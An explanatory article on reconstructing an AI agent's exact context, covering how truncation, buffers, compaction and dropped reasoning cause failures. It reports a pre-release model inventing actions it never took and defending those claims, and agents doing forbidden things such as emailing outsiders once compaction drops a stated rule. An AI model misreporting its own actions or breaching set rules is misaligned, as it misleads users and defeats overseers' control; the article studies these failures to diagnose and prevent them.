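# Reconstructing What an AI Agent Observes to Find the Causes of Its Failures

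## What does an AI agent observe, and how can that differ from its log?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, such as searching a database or running a command. Software carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which then chooses again. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and prepare research reports, and a single task can run for hours.

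People investigating an agent's failure usually start from a log of the run. During a task, a language model observes only the text and images that the software supplies for each decision, which together make up its context. The log can mislead investigators because it may contain more than the context did, or less, or the same material in another form. Reconstructing the exact context and checking whether it explains what the agent did is a new practice in AI, though air crash investigators have done something similar for decades.

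### The loop and the software around it

OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows a request through the company's coding agent, Codex. A user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The harness, which is the software around the model that runs its tools and assembles its input, puts this request at the end of a longer text and sends it all to the model. The model responds with either a final answer or a tool call, such as a command to print the README. The model cannot run the command itself, so the harness runs it, appends the output to the text it sent before, and sends the longer text to the model. This cycle repeats, possibly hundreds of times for one request, until the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call.

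The user's sentence is a small part of what the model receives. Codex puts other text ahead of it: a description of which files the agent may change and when it must ask permission, any standing instructions from configuration files, the current working directory, and definitions of the available tools. OpenAI's server then supplies the system message and sets the order in which the system message, tools and instructions appear. Codex also sends the model's earlier reasoning back to the server in encrypted form, with only a summary in plain text. A developer who saved every request from Codex would therefore still not have the exact text the model acted on.

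Harnesses also differ in how much of a tool's output they pass to the model. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to models, has separate fields in each tool result for ordinary content and structured data, but doesn't specify which the model should receive. The survey *Structured Content vs Content*, last updated in June 2026, compared the source code of open-source agent programs and found four practices among 19 entries. Ten forward only the ordinary content, four drop the ordinary text whenever structured data is present, four forward everything, and one forwards whichever fields aren't empty. Microsoft's agent-framework appears twice because its Python version withholds the structured data and its .NET version doesn't. These differences often don't matter, because the standard recommends that tools also copy the structured data into the ordinary content.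 If a tool omits that copy, two agents can act on different information even though their harnesses received the same reply.

### What the model chooses from

Partial observability is the condition of having to act without seeing the full state of the environment. The usual mathematical treatment is the partially observable Markov decision process, which Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, apply to language-model agents. At step t the world is in some state sₜ, which the agent never observes directly. The agent takes an action aₜ. The world moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action, and the agent gets an observation oₜ, with probabilities that depend on the new state and the action:

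sₜ₊₁ ~ T(· | sₜ, aₜ),  oₜ ~ O(· | sₜ₊₁, aₜ)

If u stands for the user's instruction, the complete history before decision t is

hₜ = (u, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

In the textbook version the agent chooses on the basis of hₜ. A language-model agent may have less to go on. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, separate the complete history hₜ from the context zₜ that the model actually gets, and write the choice of action as

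aₜ ~ M(· | zₜ)

The model M draws its next action from a probability distribution that depends on zₜ. The history affects that action only through the parts of it that zₜ includes. In the special case where the model receives the full history, zₜ = hₜ.

In general, some function φ turns the history into the text that the model receives, so that zₜ = φ(hₜ). Chattopadhayay and Halder call φ a serialiser and point out that it loses information, depends on the order of events, and can produce different texts from histories that carry the same evidence. If two histories h and h′ differ only in a passage that φ removes, then φ(h) = φ(h′), and the model assigns the same probabilities to its possible actions in both cases. If the correct answers differ and the model answers at once, its probabilities of being right in the two cases add up to at most one. A more capable or better-intentioned model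 has the same limit unless it gets more information before answering.

Even when everything works as intended, zₜ can differ from hₜ. Models recall details less reliably as their context grows, so Anthropic advises developers to look for the smallest set of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) that the task requires, and to choose again at each call. *Context editing*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, describes a feature that automates part of this. Developers can have the server delete old tool results once the input grows too long. By default, deletion starts above 100,000 tokens, keeps the three most recent tool uses, and leaves a placeholder for each deleted result. The server does this just before the text reaches the model, while the developer's application keeps the "full, unmodified conversation history".

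A developer who logs that history has a copy of hₜ and may easily mistake it for zₜ. The server reports how many tool results it cleared, so anyone who stores that report can tell that hₜ and zₜ differ. Other systems use compaction, which replaces older history with a shorter summary. Min and colleagues note that the model then has no other record of its past.

### Three records of one event

An investigator of a failed run must distinguish the state of the world, the record that the developer or user can look at, and the exact input to the model. The record causes most of the confusion because it resembles the other two. It may be a trace, which is the stored record of a run, or an on-screen display. OpenAI's *Reference* for developers of apps inside ChatGPT describes a part of each tool result that goes to the display and never to the model, so a user can read something in the conversation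 window that the model did not receive. The opposite also happens. For Codex, OpenAI's server adds a system message to the model's input that is absent from the request the developer's machine sent.

In a hypothetical case, a customer of an online shop asks its support agent whether an order will arrive on Friday. The agent calls a lookup tool, and the database returns the order's record, which contains a number, an address, a long list of items, a promised delivery date of Friday and, at the end, a field marked "delayed: true". The harness truncates tool output, which means it cuts off anything past a size limit, here 2,000 characters. The record has 2,300, so the harness drops the last 300, including the "delayed" field. The agent tells the customer that the order is on time.

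| Record | What it contains about the order |
|---|---|
| State of the world | The parcel is in a depot and will not leave before Monday |
| Developer's log | The full database record, including "delayed: true", followed by the agent's reply |
| Model's exact input | The first 2,000 characters of the record, with Friday as the promised date and no mention of a delay |

As the third row shows, the model never received the field showing that the order was late, so disregard for that field cannot explain why it wrote "on time". If the order had been on time and its record otherwise identical, the model would have received the same 2,000 characters and been just as likely to give the same reply. A developer who opens the log, however, sees the truth one line above the false statement and is likely to conclude, wrongly, that the agent was careless or preferred pleasing the customer to informing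 them. Inferring a model's aims from its behaviour is hard even with complete records.

The cut does not fully explain why the model said without qualification that the order would arrive on time. Suppose that one in ten of this shop's orders runs late, and that nothing in the remaining text indicates whether this one will. A perfect reasoner with the shortened record would put the chance of on-time delivery at 90 per cent, and might say "probably" or look the order up again. The rest of the explanation might depend on whether the harness left any sign that it had cut the record.

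An observation gap is a difference between what the model received and what it needed to act correctly. The missing field is an example. Many differences between zₜ and hₜ are not observation gaps. For instance, an agent that has finished with a directory listing loses nothing when the server deletes it. A gap can also exist when zₜ and hₜ are identical. If the shop's database had not yet recorded the delay, the log and the model's input would have matched, but both would have been wrong about the parcel.

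An observation audit reconstructs the model's exact input at one decision and checks it for observation gaps. In the shop's case, the decision is the reply to the customer. The auditor retrieves the text the model received or, if nobody stored it, rebuilds it by applying the 2,000-character rule to the logged output. The auditor then lists what a correct reply required and looks for each item in that text.

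Real agents have similar problems. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because it does not receive all the error messages in the terminal, and a support agent that gives generic advice whenever a rate limit keeps it from the customer's order history. The paper sorts the causes of incidents into system factors, such as training and harness design; contextual factors, such as the tools and information available during the task; and cognitive errors, such as failing to attend to an input. An investigator who had only the log would probably classify the late parcel case as a cognitive error and recommend a better model. The exact input points to the harness, where a higher limit or a different order of fields would fix the fault.

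### The precedent in accident investigation

A similar argument arose in aviation. Investigators had blamed pilots for military crashes because the aircraft could fly, other pilots flew them safely, and the data needed to understand the situation was in the cockpit. Woods and Cook's *Perspectives on Human Error* describes how the psychologists Fitts and Jones studied the cockpits in 1947. They found that, given the design of the displays and the layout of the controls, pilots misread instruments or used the wrong control fairly often, especially when they were busy. The useful response was to redesign the displays and controls.

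Investigators who already know the outcome can easily blame the people involved. In experiments that Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, participants who knew the outcome of an event judged it more likely than participants who did not, even though Fischhoff had told them to ignore what they knew. Later work found that people also overestimate what others could have known beforehand. Professional training does little to prevent this. In a 1991 study, anaesthesiologists rated identical care as substandard when the patient did badly and as acceptable when the patient did not. Woods and Cook describe reviewers who cannot understand how anyone missed what now looks obvious, so they question motives and conclude that the people involved did not try hard enough, or worse. The developer who read "delayed: true" in the shop's log before reading the reply is in the same position.

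Dekker (2002), in *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents*, wants investigators to ask of the people involved, "why did this assessment or action make sense to them at the time?" The question is based on the principle of local rationality, which holds that people do what is reasonable given their knowledge, goals and resources at that moment. Dekker's main example is the airliner that hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in 1995 after an unnoticed left turn. Boeing, the manufacturer, listed what would have indicated the turn, including a map display ("if selected") and a bank angle of about 16 degrees. Dekker argues that such a list shows only that the data were available. Whether the crew could have observed them depends on what else they were doing and where their attention was. Dekker's method starts with a chronology free of psychological terms and divides it into episodes. The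 investigator then works out how the world looked during each episode, and only afterwards turns to goals, attention and general concepts.

Ezell and colleagues draw on this tradition, and part of it works better for AI agents than for people. A developer can store a model's entire input, whereas nobody can recover exactly what a pilot looked at. The stored input still shows only that information was available, in Dekker's sense, since a model can fail to use what its context contains. The principle of local rationality transfers less well. Dekker can assume that people do not come to work to crash aeroplanes, but a model's training may have left it misaligned, meaning disposed to act against what its developers or users intend. An investigator therefore has to treat "it made sense given the input" as a hypothesis and test it.

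Dekker also warns that saying what people could have done differently does not explain what they did. A crash investigator cannot put the same crew back into the same minute with one instrument changed, but someone investigating an agent can do something close to this. They can restore the missing field, run the model again many times from the same point, and count how often the reply changes, a procedure known as resampling. The inquiry into a failed run must therefore establish what the model received and whether it would have acted differently had it received something else.

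## Where is information lost or changed before it reaches the model?

In the case of the late parcel, a harness cut one database record. Real tool results pass through several pieces of software on the way to the model, and any of them can remove or alter something. The tool turns part of the world into a reply. A transport layer, such as a pipe between two programs or a network connection, carries the reply to the harness. The harness shortens and formats it and adds it to the history, and the model provider's server may edit that history again. If s is the state of the world when the tool runs, and r is the text about it that finally reaches the model, then

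r = φ_server(φ_harness(φ_transport(φ_tool(s))))

Each stage receives only the previous stage's output, so text that the transport drops is missing from every later stage. The agent can recover that text only by making another call. An auditor can locate a loss by comparing a stage's input with its output, if both were stored.

### What the tool returns

Some tools return only part of what they find. In May 2026 a customer connected Claude to Front, which makes shared-inbox software, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The customer's post, *How to Read Full Message Content with MCP* (jeremy, 2026), reports that the tool gave Claude only the first 200 characters of each message and that Claude could find no other tool or setting to return the rest. A Front employee replied that the team was working on a fix. The log and the model's context hold the same 200 characters, so an auditor has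 to open the original message to see what was left out.

Search tools can miss relevant items entirely. *Agents Don't Paginate* (Petrova, Mazniak and State, 2026) simulated the keyword searches that coding agents run, using 500 bug reports from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. For 221 of the reports, the results did not include the file that the human programmer had changed to fix the bug. In one of these cases, the file's path shared no words with the bug report. A real agent could search again with other words, but it would first need some reason to think that the right file was missing.

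Tools designed for large results often return one page at a time and leave the agent to request the next. Petrova and her co-authors run software that sits between coding agents and services such as issue trackers, and it shortens replies that exceed the agent's budget. In the software's logs, 37 per cent of one type of call and 28 per cent of another produced more than 8,000 tokens, but the agents never asked for a second chunk. The logs come from a single deployment, and no outside team has checked this finding.

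*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024), an older study of how the interface between a model and a computer affects programming performance, found the opposite behaviour. When GPT-4 Turbo had a search tool that displayed one match at a time, it tended to call "next" until it had gone through every match. It solved 12.0 per cent of 300 programming tasks with this tool, compared with 15.7 per cent with no search tool and 18.0 per cent with a tool that listed the matches briefly on one screen. If there were more than 50 matches, the listing tool showed none and suggested a narrower query. The models and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison with the 2026 logs, but an auditor can't assume that an agent read the later pages, or that it didn't.

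An empty result can be more misleading than a short one. Many commands print nothing when they succeed, and a search prints nothing when it finds no match. The same blank could mean that a file was saved, that a customer has no orders, or that the query went to the wrong database. SWE-agent's harness replaces the blank with the message "Your command ran successfully and did not produce any output". Yang and colleagues added this message for clarity but did not measure its effect separately. The model can learn from it that the command finished, but not whether it was the right command, because a search of the wrong folder also runs successfully.

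An error message can reach the agent intact and still omit what the agent needs. Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, collected 3,001 error messages from 150 widely used MCP servers. Of these, 949 included instructions for what to do next, and half of those instructions depended on information about the caller that the server did not have. For example, messages about expired credentials usually asked for a terminal command, a configuration change or a visit to a web page, though many agents can only call the server's own tools. Xu and Wu tested five OpenAI models that could only call those tools and found that the models followed the instructions in the messages. Replacing the terminal command with the name of the server's login tool raised recovery from expired credentials to 84 per cent. For rate limits, where the usual advice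 was to wait and retry, naming the call to repeat raised recovery to 88 per cent.

### Buffers and size limits

A reply passes through fixed-size buffers on its way to the harness. *MCPToolBench++* (2025), a benchmark of tool use, lists calls to a web search service that failed with the message "chunk is longer than limit". Python's stream reader produces this message when a line is too long for its buffer, so the service had replied but its reply did not reach the harness.

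Overflow does not always cause an error. nsheaps (2025) proposed a fix for MCP Inspector, a program for testing servers, because under some conditions it lost all output after 8,192 characters. This left the output's JSON, a text format for structured data, broken. Ordinary software stops when it tries to read broken JSON, but Pan points out in *Silent Tool Truncation* that a language model usually works with the part it has and infers the rest, so the failure appears later as a confident wrong answer.

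Harnesses also deliberately limit tool output, since one command can print more than a model can take in. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* says that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, limits tool responses to 25,000 tokens by default. In an example on Xpoz's help page *Claude Code*, a response ran to 25,013 tokens, so the harness withheld all of it and returned an error with instructions to use pagination or filters. According to Claude Code Digest (2026), a version released on 2 April 2026 lets a tool raise its own limit to as much as 500,000 characters, while earlier versions cut large results or moved them to files. An auditor therefore needs to know which version was running to reconstruct what the model received.

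OpenAI's Codex had a much lower limit in 2025. The model's instructions included a warning that command output would be cut off at 10 kilobytes or 256 lines, until dylan-hurd-oai (2025), a Codex developer, revised the passage that December. Kellogg (2025), in *codex truncated tool calls*, quotes the programmer Mario Zechner as saying that the model received only the first and last 128 lines. This method works well for commands that print their conclusion last, but it can omit a failure in the middle of a long test run.

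Some harnesses save the full text of output they cut. Google's Gemini CLI puts it in a temporary file, and a change by SandyTao520 extended this from shell commands to MCP tools. Text can still be lost, depending on the order in which such rules apply. A 2026 bug report about the coding agent Cursor, *The 20k-40k character loss zone for the Shell tool*, describes a harness that cuts shell output at 20,000 characters but saves the full text only when it reaches 40,000. An agent could recover all of a 45,000-character output but only two thirds of a 30,000-character one. The evidence is weak, because the reporter relied on what agents had written about their own tools and proposed to reproduce the fault by describing it to an agent and asking for confirmation.

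The limit on how much of a tool's response reaches the model can change even when the tool does not. In *Tool response truncation on MCP connector responses that previously worked*, a developer describes a server that gives ChatGPT a list of valid search filters before each search. The list began to arrive incomplete, though the developer had changed neither the server nor the list's size, and ChatGPT made invalid searches as a result. Someone reading only the server's logs would think the model had become worse at following a specification.

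It is hard to say how common such faults are. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) classifies reported bugs and places 18 under the handling of tool responses, seven of which concern size and continuation. Bug reports undercount silent cuts because someone has to notice a cut before reporting it.

### When a notice helps

Many harnesses leave a marker where they have removed text, but this may not be enough if the model has no way to read the missing text. In a small test on the programming site indepth.dev, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to repair one bug in a small to-do application. With full tool results, it succeeded in all three runs. When the harness shortened every result to its first 500 characters and a marker, the model failed in all three, at about six times the cost. The faulty line came after character 500, and the tool for reading files had no option to start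 further down. In a third version, the harness shortened only older results and left the three newest whole, and the model again succeeded every time. Three runs on one bug cannot establish a success rate, but the set-up makes the reason for the failures clear.

A notice can also be written for the wrong reader. In a forum post titled *Content truncated*, a customer of Groq, a company that runs models for developers, reported that the model received shortened versions of large tool results, with a note saying the full output was "available in response". The developer's copy of the response did contain the full output, but the model had no access to that copy.

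Anthropic recommends that a truncation notice tell the agent what to do next, for instance to run several narrow searches instead of a broad one. *Stratum* (2026), a memory system for coding agents, goes further and forbids silent cuts. Every reply gives the current page, the total number of pages, whether more content exists, and a hint about where to find it. This shows the model when content is missing, but if the agents in the logs that Petrova and colleagues studied are typical, some will still not request the next page.

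### Form and quantity

Text can also pass through every stage intact but reach the model in a form it uses badly. Anthropic found that the choice of text format (XML, JSON or Markdown) can affect results, and that no format is best for every task. Claude also retrieved items more precisely when tools replaced long alphanumeric identifiers with meaningful names or simple numbers. Anthropic gives no figures for either effect.

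Yang and colleagues measured the effect of quantity by varying how much of a file SWE-agent's viewer displayed, using GPT-4 Turbo on the same 300 tasks. The viewer also shows the file's total length and the number of lines above and below the displayed part.

| Lines displayed at once | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| 30 | 14.3% |
| 100 | 18.0% |
| Whole file | 12.7% |

The gap between the best and worst settings is about 16 tasks. The whole file includes everything in the 100-line window, so the lower score in the last row cannot come from missing text. Models now handle much longer inputs, so the best window for a 2024 model may be a poor choice today and shouldn't be used as a guide. The results were early evidence that a developer could change an agent's success rate considerably while using the same model.

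In a more recent test of whether the order of items matters, Petrova and colleagues gave five models lists of files and asked which file a bug report concerned. A better ranking method put the right file first in about 70 per cent of the lists, up from 50 per cent, yet each model's accuracy changed by less than three percentage points. The researchers conclude that the right file needs to be in the list but that its position matters little. However, their prompt told the models to ignore the order, so the experiment is weak evidence of how models treat order without that instruction. Every list also came from a search that had found the right file, so the experiment did not measure how leaving the file out affects accuracy.

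### When only the display is cut

Sometimes the model receives everything but the developer sees a shortened version. An investigator may then wrongly conclude that the model lacked a fact, and excuse a real mistake. For example, *fix(tui): limit user shell output by screen lines* (muyuanjin, December 2025) capped how much of a user's shell output Codex displays in the terminal, so that a few very long lines could not flood the screen. This cap is separate from the cap on the model's input.

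Text can be cut off on the user's screen and in the model's input at the same time. In *Notion MCP Tools Descriptions Incomplete/Truncated in Cursor, Causing Function Malfunctions*, a Cursor user asked why a tool's description appeared incomplete. According to the reply, a fault in the window prevented scrolling through long descriptions, which affected only the human reader. Cursor also cut each description at 6,500 characters before giving it to the model, so fixing the scrolling would have let the user read text that the model still did not have. One description from Notion, the note-taking service, was about 14,700 characters long.

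A 2025 bug report about Claude Code, issue 2638 in its public tracker, leaves unclear whether text was lost before it reached the model or only in the display. Tool replies of 8,000 characters appeared as about 700. Pan attributes this in one passage to a display limit, and in another partly to a buffer overflow that left the full reply in a temporary file the model never received. If the buffer was at fault, the agent was working from less than a tenth of the reply, but if only the display was, the agent had the whole reply and its mistakes need another explanation. The visible transcript would look the same in both cases, so only the model's stored input could show which one occurred.

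### Missing and stale state

Some facts never enter the pipeline because no tool call retrieves them. A model has no clock, so it has the date only if its context includes it. Even a correct date can cause problems. After launching Claude's web search tool, Anthropic noticed that Claude was needlessly adding "2025" to its queries, which skewed the results, and fixed this by rewriting the tool's description.

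The working directory, the folder in which a command runs, is another such fact. The same command can delete a temporary file in one folder and a user's work in another. SWE-agent repeats the current folder and the open file at every step, which helps the agent keep track of where it is after moving between folders.

Other facts reach the model and then go out of date. When an agent reads a file, a copy enters its context, and that copy stays the same even if a colleague or another agent then edits the file. Some editing tools guard against this by requiring the agent to quote the exact passage it wants to replace. *MCPToolBench++* lists failed edits in which the tool could find no exact match. The file may have changed since the agent read it, or the model may have misquoted it, and an auditor needs the earlier tool output to tell which. A tool that overwrites the whole file gives no such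 error and erases any changes others have made since the agent read it.

An agent's own edits also make its earlier readings of a file out of date. SWE-agent's editor shows the new version of a file after each change, and its harness cuts all but the five latest tool outputs to one line each, partly to keep outdated file contents out of view. The agent solved 18.0 per cent of tasks this way and 15.0 per cent with its full history. Because the full history was also longer, the comparison by Yang and colleagues does not separate the effect of stale text from the effect of length. Rereading a file can also mislead an auditor, because it may return a newer version than the agent received, according to the indepth.dev test.

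### The Claude Code fault of March and April 2026

An agent's context also includes its own earlier reasoning. Losing that reasoning can be as damaging as losing a tool result, and harder to notice. In early March 2026, users of Claude Code began complaining that its work had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in its products. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning. On 16 April it added an instruction to write briefly, which lowered the score on one evaluation by 3 per cent. The change on 26 March is most relevant here because it removed information from the model's context.

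Claude normally receives its earlier reasoning with the rest of the history, so at each turn it has a record of why it made its previous edits and tool calls. To save money, the server caches a processed copy of recent input and discards it after a period without activity. A user who returns after more than an hour must therefore pay to process the whole history again. Anthropic decided to make this cheaper by clearing old reasoning once, when the user returned, and keeping all later reasoning.

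Once a session had been idle for an hour, the code kept clearing Claude's reasoning instead of clearing it once. Every later request made the server discard all but the latest block. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of using a tool, the message counted as a new turn, and even the reasoning behind the current work disappeared. Claude still had its actions and their results, but less and less of the reasoning behind them. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. Because each deletion changed the input, the server could not reuse its cache, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected.

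The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. One reason is that the fault appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so a test that starts a fresh session does not trigger it. Two unrelated experiments then hindered the investigation. One affected message queuing on internal servers. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the fault in most command-line sessions, so Anthropic missed it even when testing the version that customers used. The three changes also reached different users at different times, which made the complaints look like a general, inconsistent decline. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* adds that staff were using different builds from the public. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause,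 and released the repair on 10 April.

Idle sessions, which Anthropic called a corner case, were normal for some customers. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) counted 11 open sessions that he had left for an hour or longer, and estimated that he did more of his prompting in such sessions than in new ones. Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not.

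Anthropic published no measurement of the missing reasoning's effect alone, so it is uncertain how much of the decline it caused. InfoQ reports that Stella Laurenzo audited 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from studying code before changing it towards editing straight away. The missing reasoning could produce that pattern, but so could the lower reasoning setting, which was in force for much of the same period.

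Server-side losses of this kind may not be unique to Anthropic. In *OpenAIConversationsSession loses prior assistant items on gpt-5.4 / gpt-5.5*, a developer reports that assistant messages were in OpenAI's stored conversation immediately after a turn but were missing by the next one, although the developer's program had deleted nothing.

### Reasoning removed by design

Some systems discard reasoning on purpose, whereas the removal in the Claude Code case was accidental. *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, published by the research group Transluce in April 2025, reports that this OpenAI reasoning model often claimed to have taken actions it could not have taken, such as running code on a laptop, and defended these claims when users questioned them. Transluce suggested several possible causes. Most concerned training, but one was that the model did not receive its reasoning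 from earlier turns, so when a user asked how it had reached an answer, it no longer had the record.

The support for this idea was indirect. Transluce found such inventions more often in OpenAI's reasoning models than in its GPT models, which had no hidden reasoning to lose, but OpenAI had also trained the two groups differently. Transluce offered the missing reasoning as a hypothesis and did not test it by putting the reasoning back. Even if the hypothesis is right, it explains only why the model could not give a true account, not why it made up a false one instead of saying that it did not know.

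Better measurements came in 2026 from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games whose rules the model has to discover by playing. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published earlier by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, drew on 160 replays that set each action beside the model's reasoning. When OpenAI's staff examined attempts by the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, they also thought at first that the model was not very bright, because it spent a long time on each move and made little progress. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. The model still had recent moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. A person reading the reasoning from start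 to finish would have had more information than the model did.

OpenAI reran the public games, retaining the model's reasoning and using compaction instead of dropping old messages. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, on a scale that compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need. It also produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize later obtained a similar result. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score for GPT-6 Astra of 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, where the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9 per cent with a harness that retains reasoning and uses compaction. The difference is larger at the low reasoning setting, where the scores are 17.5 and 98.0 per cent.

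ARC Prize defends its standard harness as a fair way to compare models from different companies, and holds that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games by deciding for itself what to write down. On that view, the lower score is a valid measure of a different ability from working out the rules. Astra worked out the rules almost perfectly when it could keep its reasoning, so the lower score is not evidence that it was unable to. Both organisations published results only with retained reasoning and compaction switched on together, so how much each contributed to the improvement is unknown.

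## What happens when an agent's history is replaced by a summary?

A model can take in only so much text at once, and developers often set a lower limit to save money. When a long task reaches the limit, the harness can drop the oldest messages or replace them with a summary, which is called compaction. Compaction is now more common because a summary can preserve the goal and progress while freeing room for more work. It rewrites most of the context in a single step, whereas cutting one tool result leaves the rest unchanged.

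### How compaction works

Min and colleagues write the context after the latest action and result, before any shortening, as follows, with ⊕ for joining two pieces of text:

z̄ₜ₊₁ = zₜ ⊕ (aₜ, oₜ)

The harness then compares the length of z̄ₜ₊₁ with a budget of B tokens. If the text fits, the model receives it unchanged. If not, a compactor C, usually a language model with a prompt about what to keep, writes a shorter version:

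zₜ₊₁ = z̄ₜ₊₁, if |z̄ₜ₊₁| ≤ B
zₜ₊₁ = C(z̄ₜ₊₁; B), if |z̄ₜ₊₁| > B

Many harnesses leave the system message and the latest exchange as they were and summarise only what lies between. When the context fills up again, the old summary is part of the text that the compactor shortens. If Sₖ is the k-th summary and Δₖ is the new history since the previous one, then

Sₖ = C(Sₖ₋₁, Δₖ)

A detail missing from S₁ can therefore enter S₂ only if the agent came across it again in the meantime. Losses can also build up. If each compaction independently had an 80 per cent chance of keeping a detail, the chance of it surviving four compactions would be 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent.

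The compactor's prompt partly determines what survives. The prompt in OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, specifies a summary with fixed headings, including the goal, constraints and preferences, progress, and next steps. Under its instructions for later rounds, the compactor must preserve everything in the previous summary but may remove whatever is no longer relevant. Anthropic's default prompt lists the state of the work, next steps and lessons learned as things to include, and has no heading for constraints.

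Summaries have little room for detail under either prompt. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, found that summaries of 100,000-token histories were on average 182 times shorter than the originals. The length of the history hardly affected the length of the summary. One compactor wrote 672 tokens for a history of 10,000 tokens and 857 for a history of 100,000, so it could keep a much smaller share of the details in the longer history.

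### Rules that disappear

Users and companies often give an agent its rules in the conversation. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested whether agents still follow such rules after compaction. In each of nine tasks, an early message states a rule, for example that the agent must never email anyone outside the company. A lot of ordinary work follows, and then someone asks for an action that would break the rule. The request includes all the information the agent needs, so missing task information cannot explain a refusal. A program checks the agent's tool call for the forbidden effect, such as an outside address in the recipient field. Chen ran each task three times with each of seven models under seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 episodes.

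No model broke a rule while the rule was in its context. After one compaction, the models broke the rules in 30 per cent of episodes. The rate was 59 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, 19 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and zero for GLM-5.1. When Chen never stated the rule, the models took the forbidden action 47 per cent of the time, since many of the requests would have been harmless without it. Each model's figure comes from only 27 episodes, so the ranking of models is rough. The evidence for the overall effect is stronger. In a larger run with five of the models, the rate rose by 37 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 31 to 43.

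A judge model then checked 405 compacted contexts for the rule, including some from histories in which Chen had planted text meant to push the rule out. The agents never broke the rule in the 90 episodes where the summary kept it, but did so in 38 per cent of the 315 where the summary omitted it. A summary that omits the rule might be worse in other ways too, so this comparison cannot establish the cause. Chen therefore edited a summary by hand and gave GLM-5.1 both versions. The model broke the rule 60 per cent of the time when the rule was missing and never when it was restored. GLM-5.1 also obeyed the rule in an uncompacted history of 5,900 tokens, so length was not the problem there, although real histories are often much longer.

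Since one model can write the summary and another can act on it, Chen also tried every pairing of three models on the five tasks with company-specific rules. The table shows how often the acting model broke the rule.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

The figures suggest that both the compactor and the agent affect the rate of rule-breaking, although Chen concludes that only the compactor causes the failure. Averaged over acting models, the rate ranges from 9 per cent with GLM's summaries to 60 per cent with DeepSeek's. Averaged over summaries, it ranges from 29 per cent when Claude acts to 55 per cent when DeepSeek does. With 15 episodes in each cell, neither range is precise. The table does show that GLM-5.1's perfect score in the main experiment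 came largely from its summaries. GLM broke the rules more than half the time when it worked from another model's summary, so someone who compared only the agents' actions might have overestimated its obedience.

### Which rules are most at risk

Five of the nine rules were arbitrary company policies, such as a spending limit or a requirement to write emails in English. The other four were norms that models tend to follow without instruction, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Compaction raised the violation rate by an average of 50 percentage points for the company policies and 6 for the general norms. The increase was largest for the English-only rule, at 67 points, while two of the general norms showed no increase.

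Models learn the general norms in training, so those norms still affect their behaviour when the context no longer mentions them. But training cannot teach a model that one company deploys software only to one region, so if the context loses that rule, the model has no other source for it. Safety tests that cover only widely shared norms will therefore miss most of this problem.

The rule's position in the context also affects how often it is broken. Chen put the same policies in different places and found no increase in violations when they were in the system message, which the harness carried over unchanged. Violations rose by 50 points when the rule was in a user's message, 45 when it was in a memory entry and 33 when it was in a tool output. Users who can't edit the system message have to rely on these less secure places. Violations also depended on how the harness shortened the history.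 The violation rate was 38 per cent when the harness kept only recent messages, 26 per cent when a model wrote summaries, and zero when the harness always kept the oldest turn, which contained the rule.

Chen's headline figure partly reflects a severe limit on summary length. As the limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88 to 23 per cent, and violations rose from 7 to 28 per cent. Agents with longer summaries would therefore break the rules less often than the main experiment suggests, though repeated compaction would make violations more common, since they reached 78 per cent after four rounds. The effect also appeared with the summarising component of LangMem, a memory library that developers use for agents. DeepSeek broke the rules in 19 of 20 runs with it.

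### Long histories and the cost of compaction

Wang and colleagues tested a broader class of instructions in much longer histories. They define a side constraint as a user's standing instruction about how to carry out a task, such as a request to see every email draft before the agent sends it. They inserted 15 such constraints into 50 histories from each of three sources: ordinary chats, sessions with tools, and long research tasks. On average, only 17 per cent of the constraints remained after compaction.

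That average combines very different results. GPT-5.4-mini with OpenClaw's prompt kept 98 per cent of the constraints in the research tasks and under 7 per cent in the chats. Two of the methods in the average do not write summaries, and they kept almost nothing. The chat histories are artificial, since each joins about 128 separate conversations, and a compactor might reasonably treat an instruction from the first one as finished. In a test that avoids this problem by using 126 constraints from real software issues, no method kept more than 28.6 per cent.

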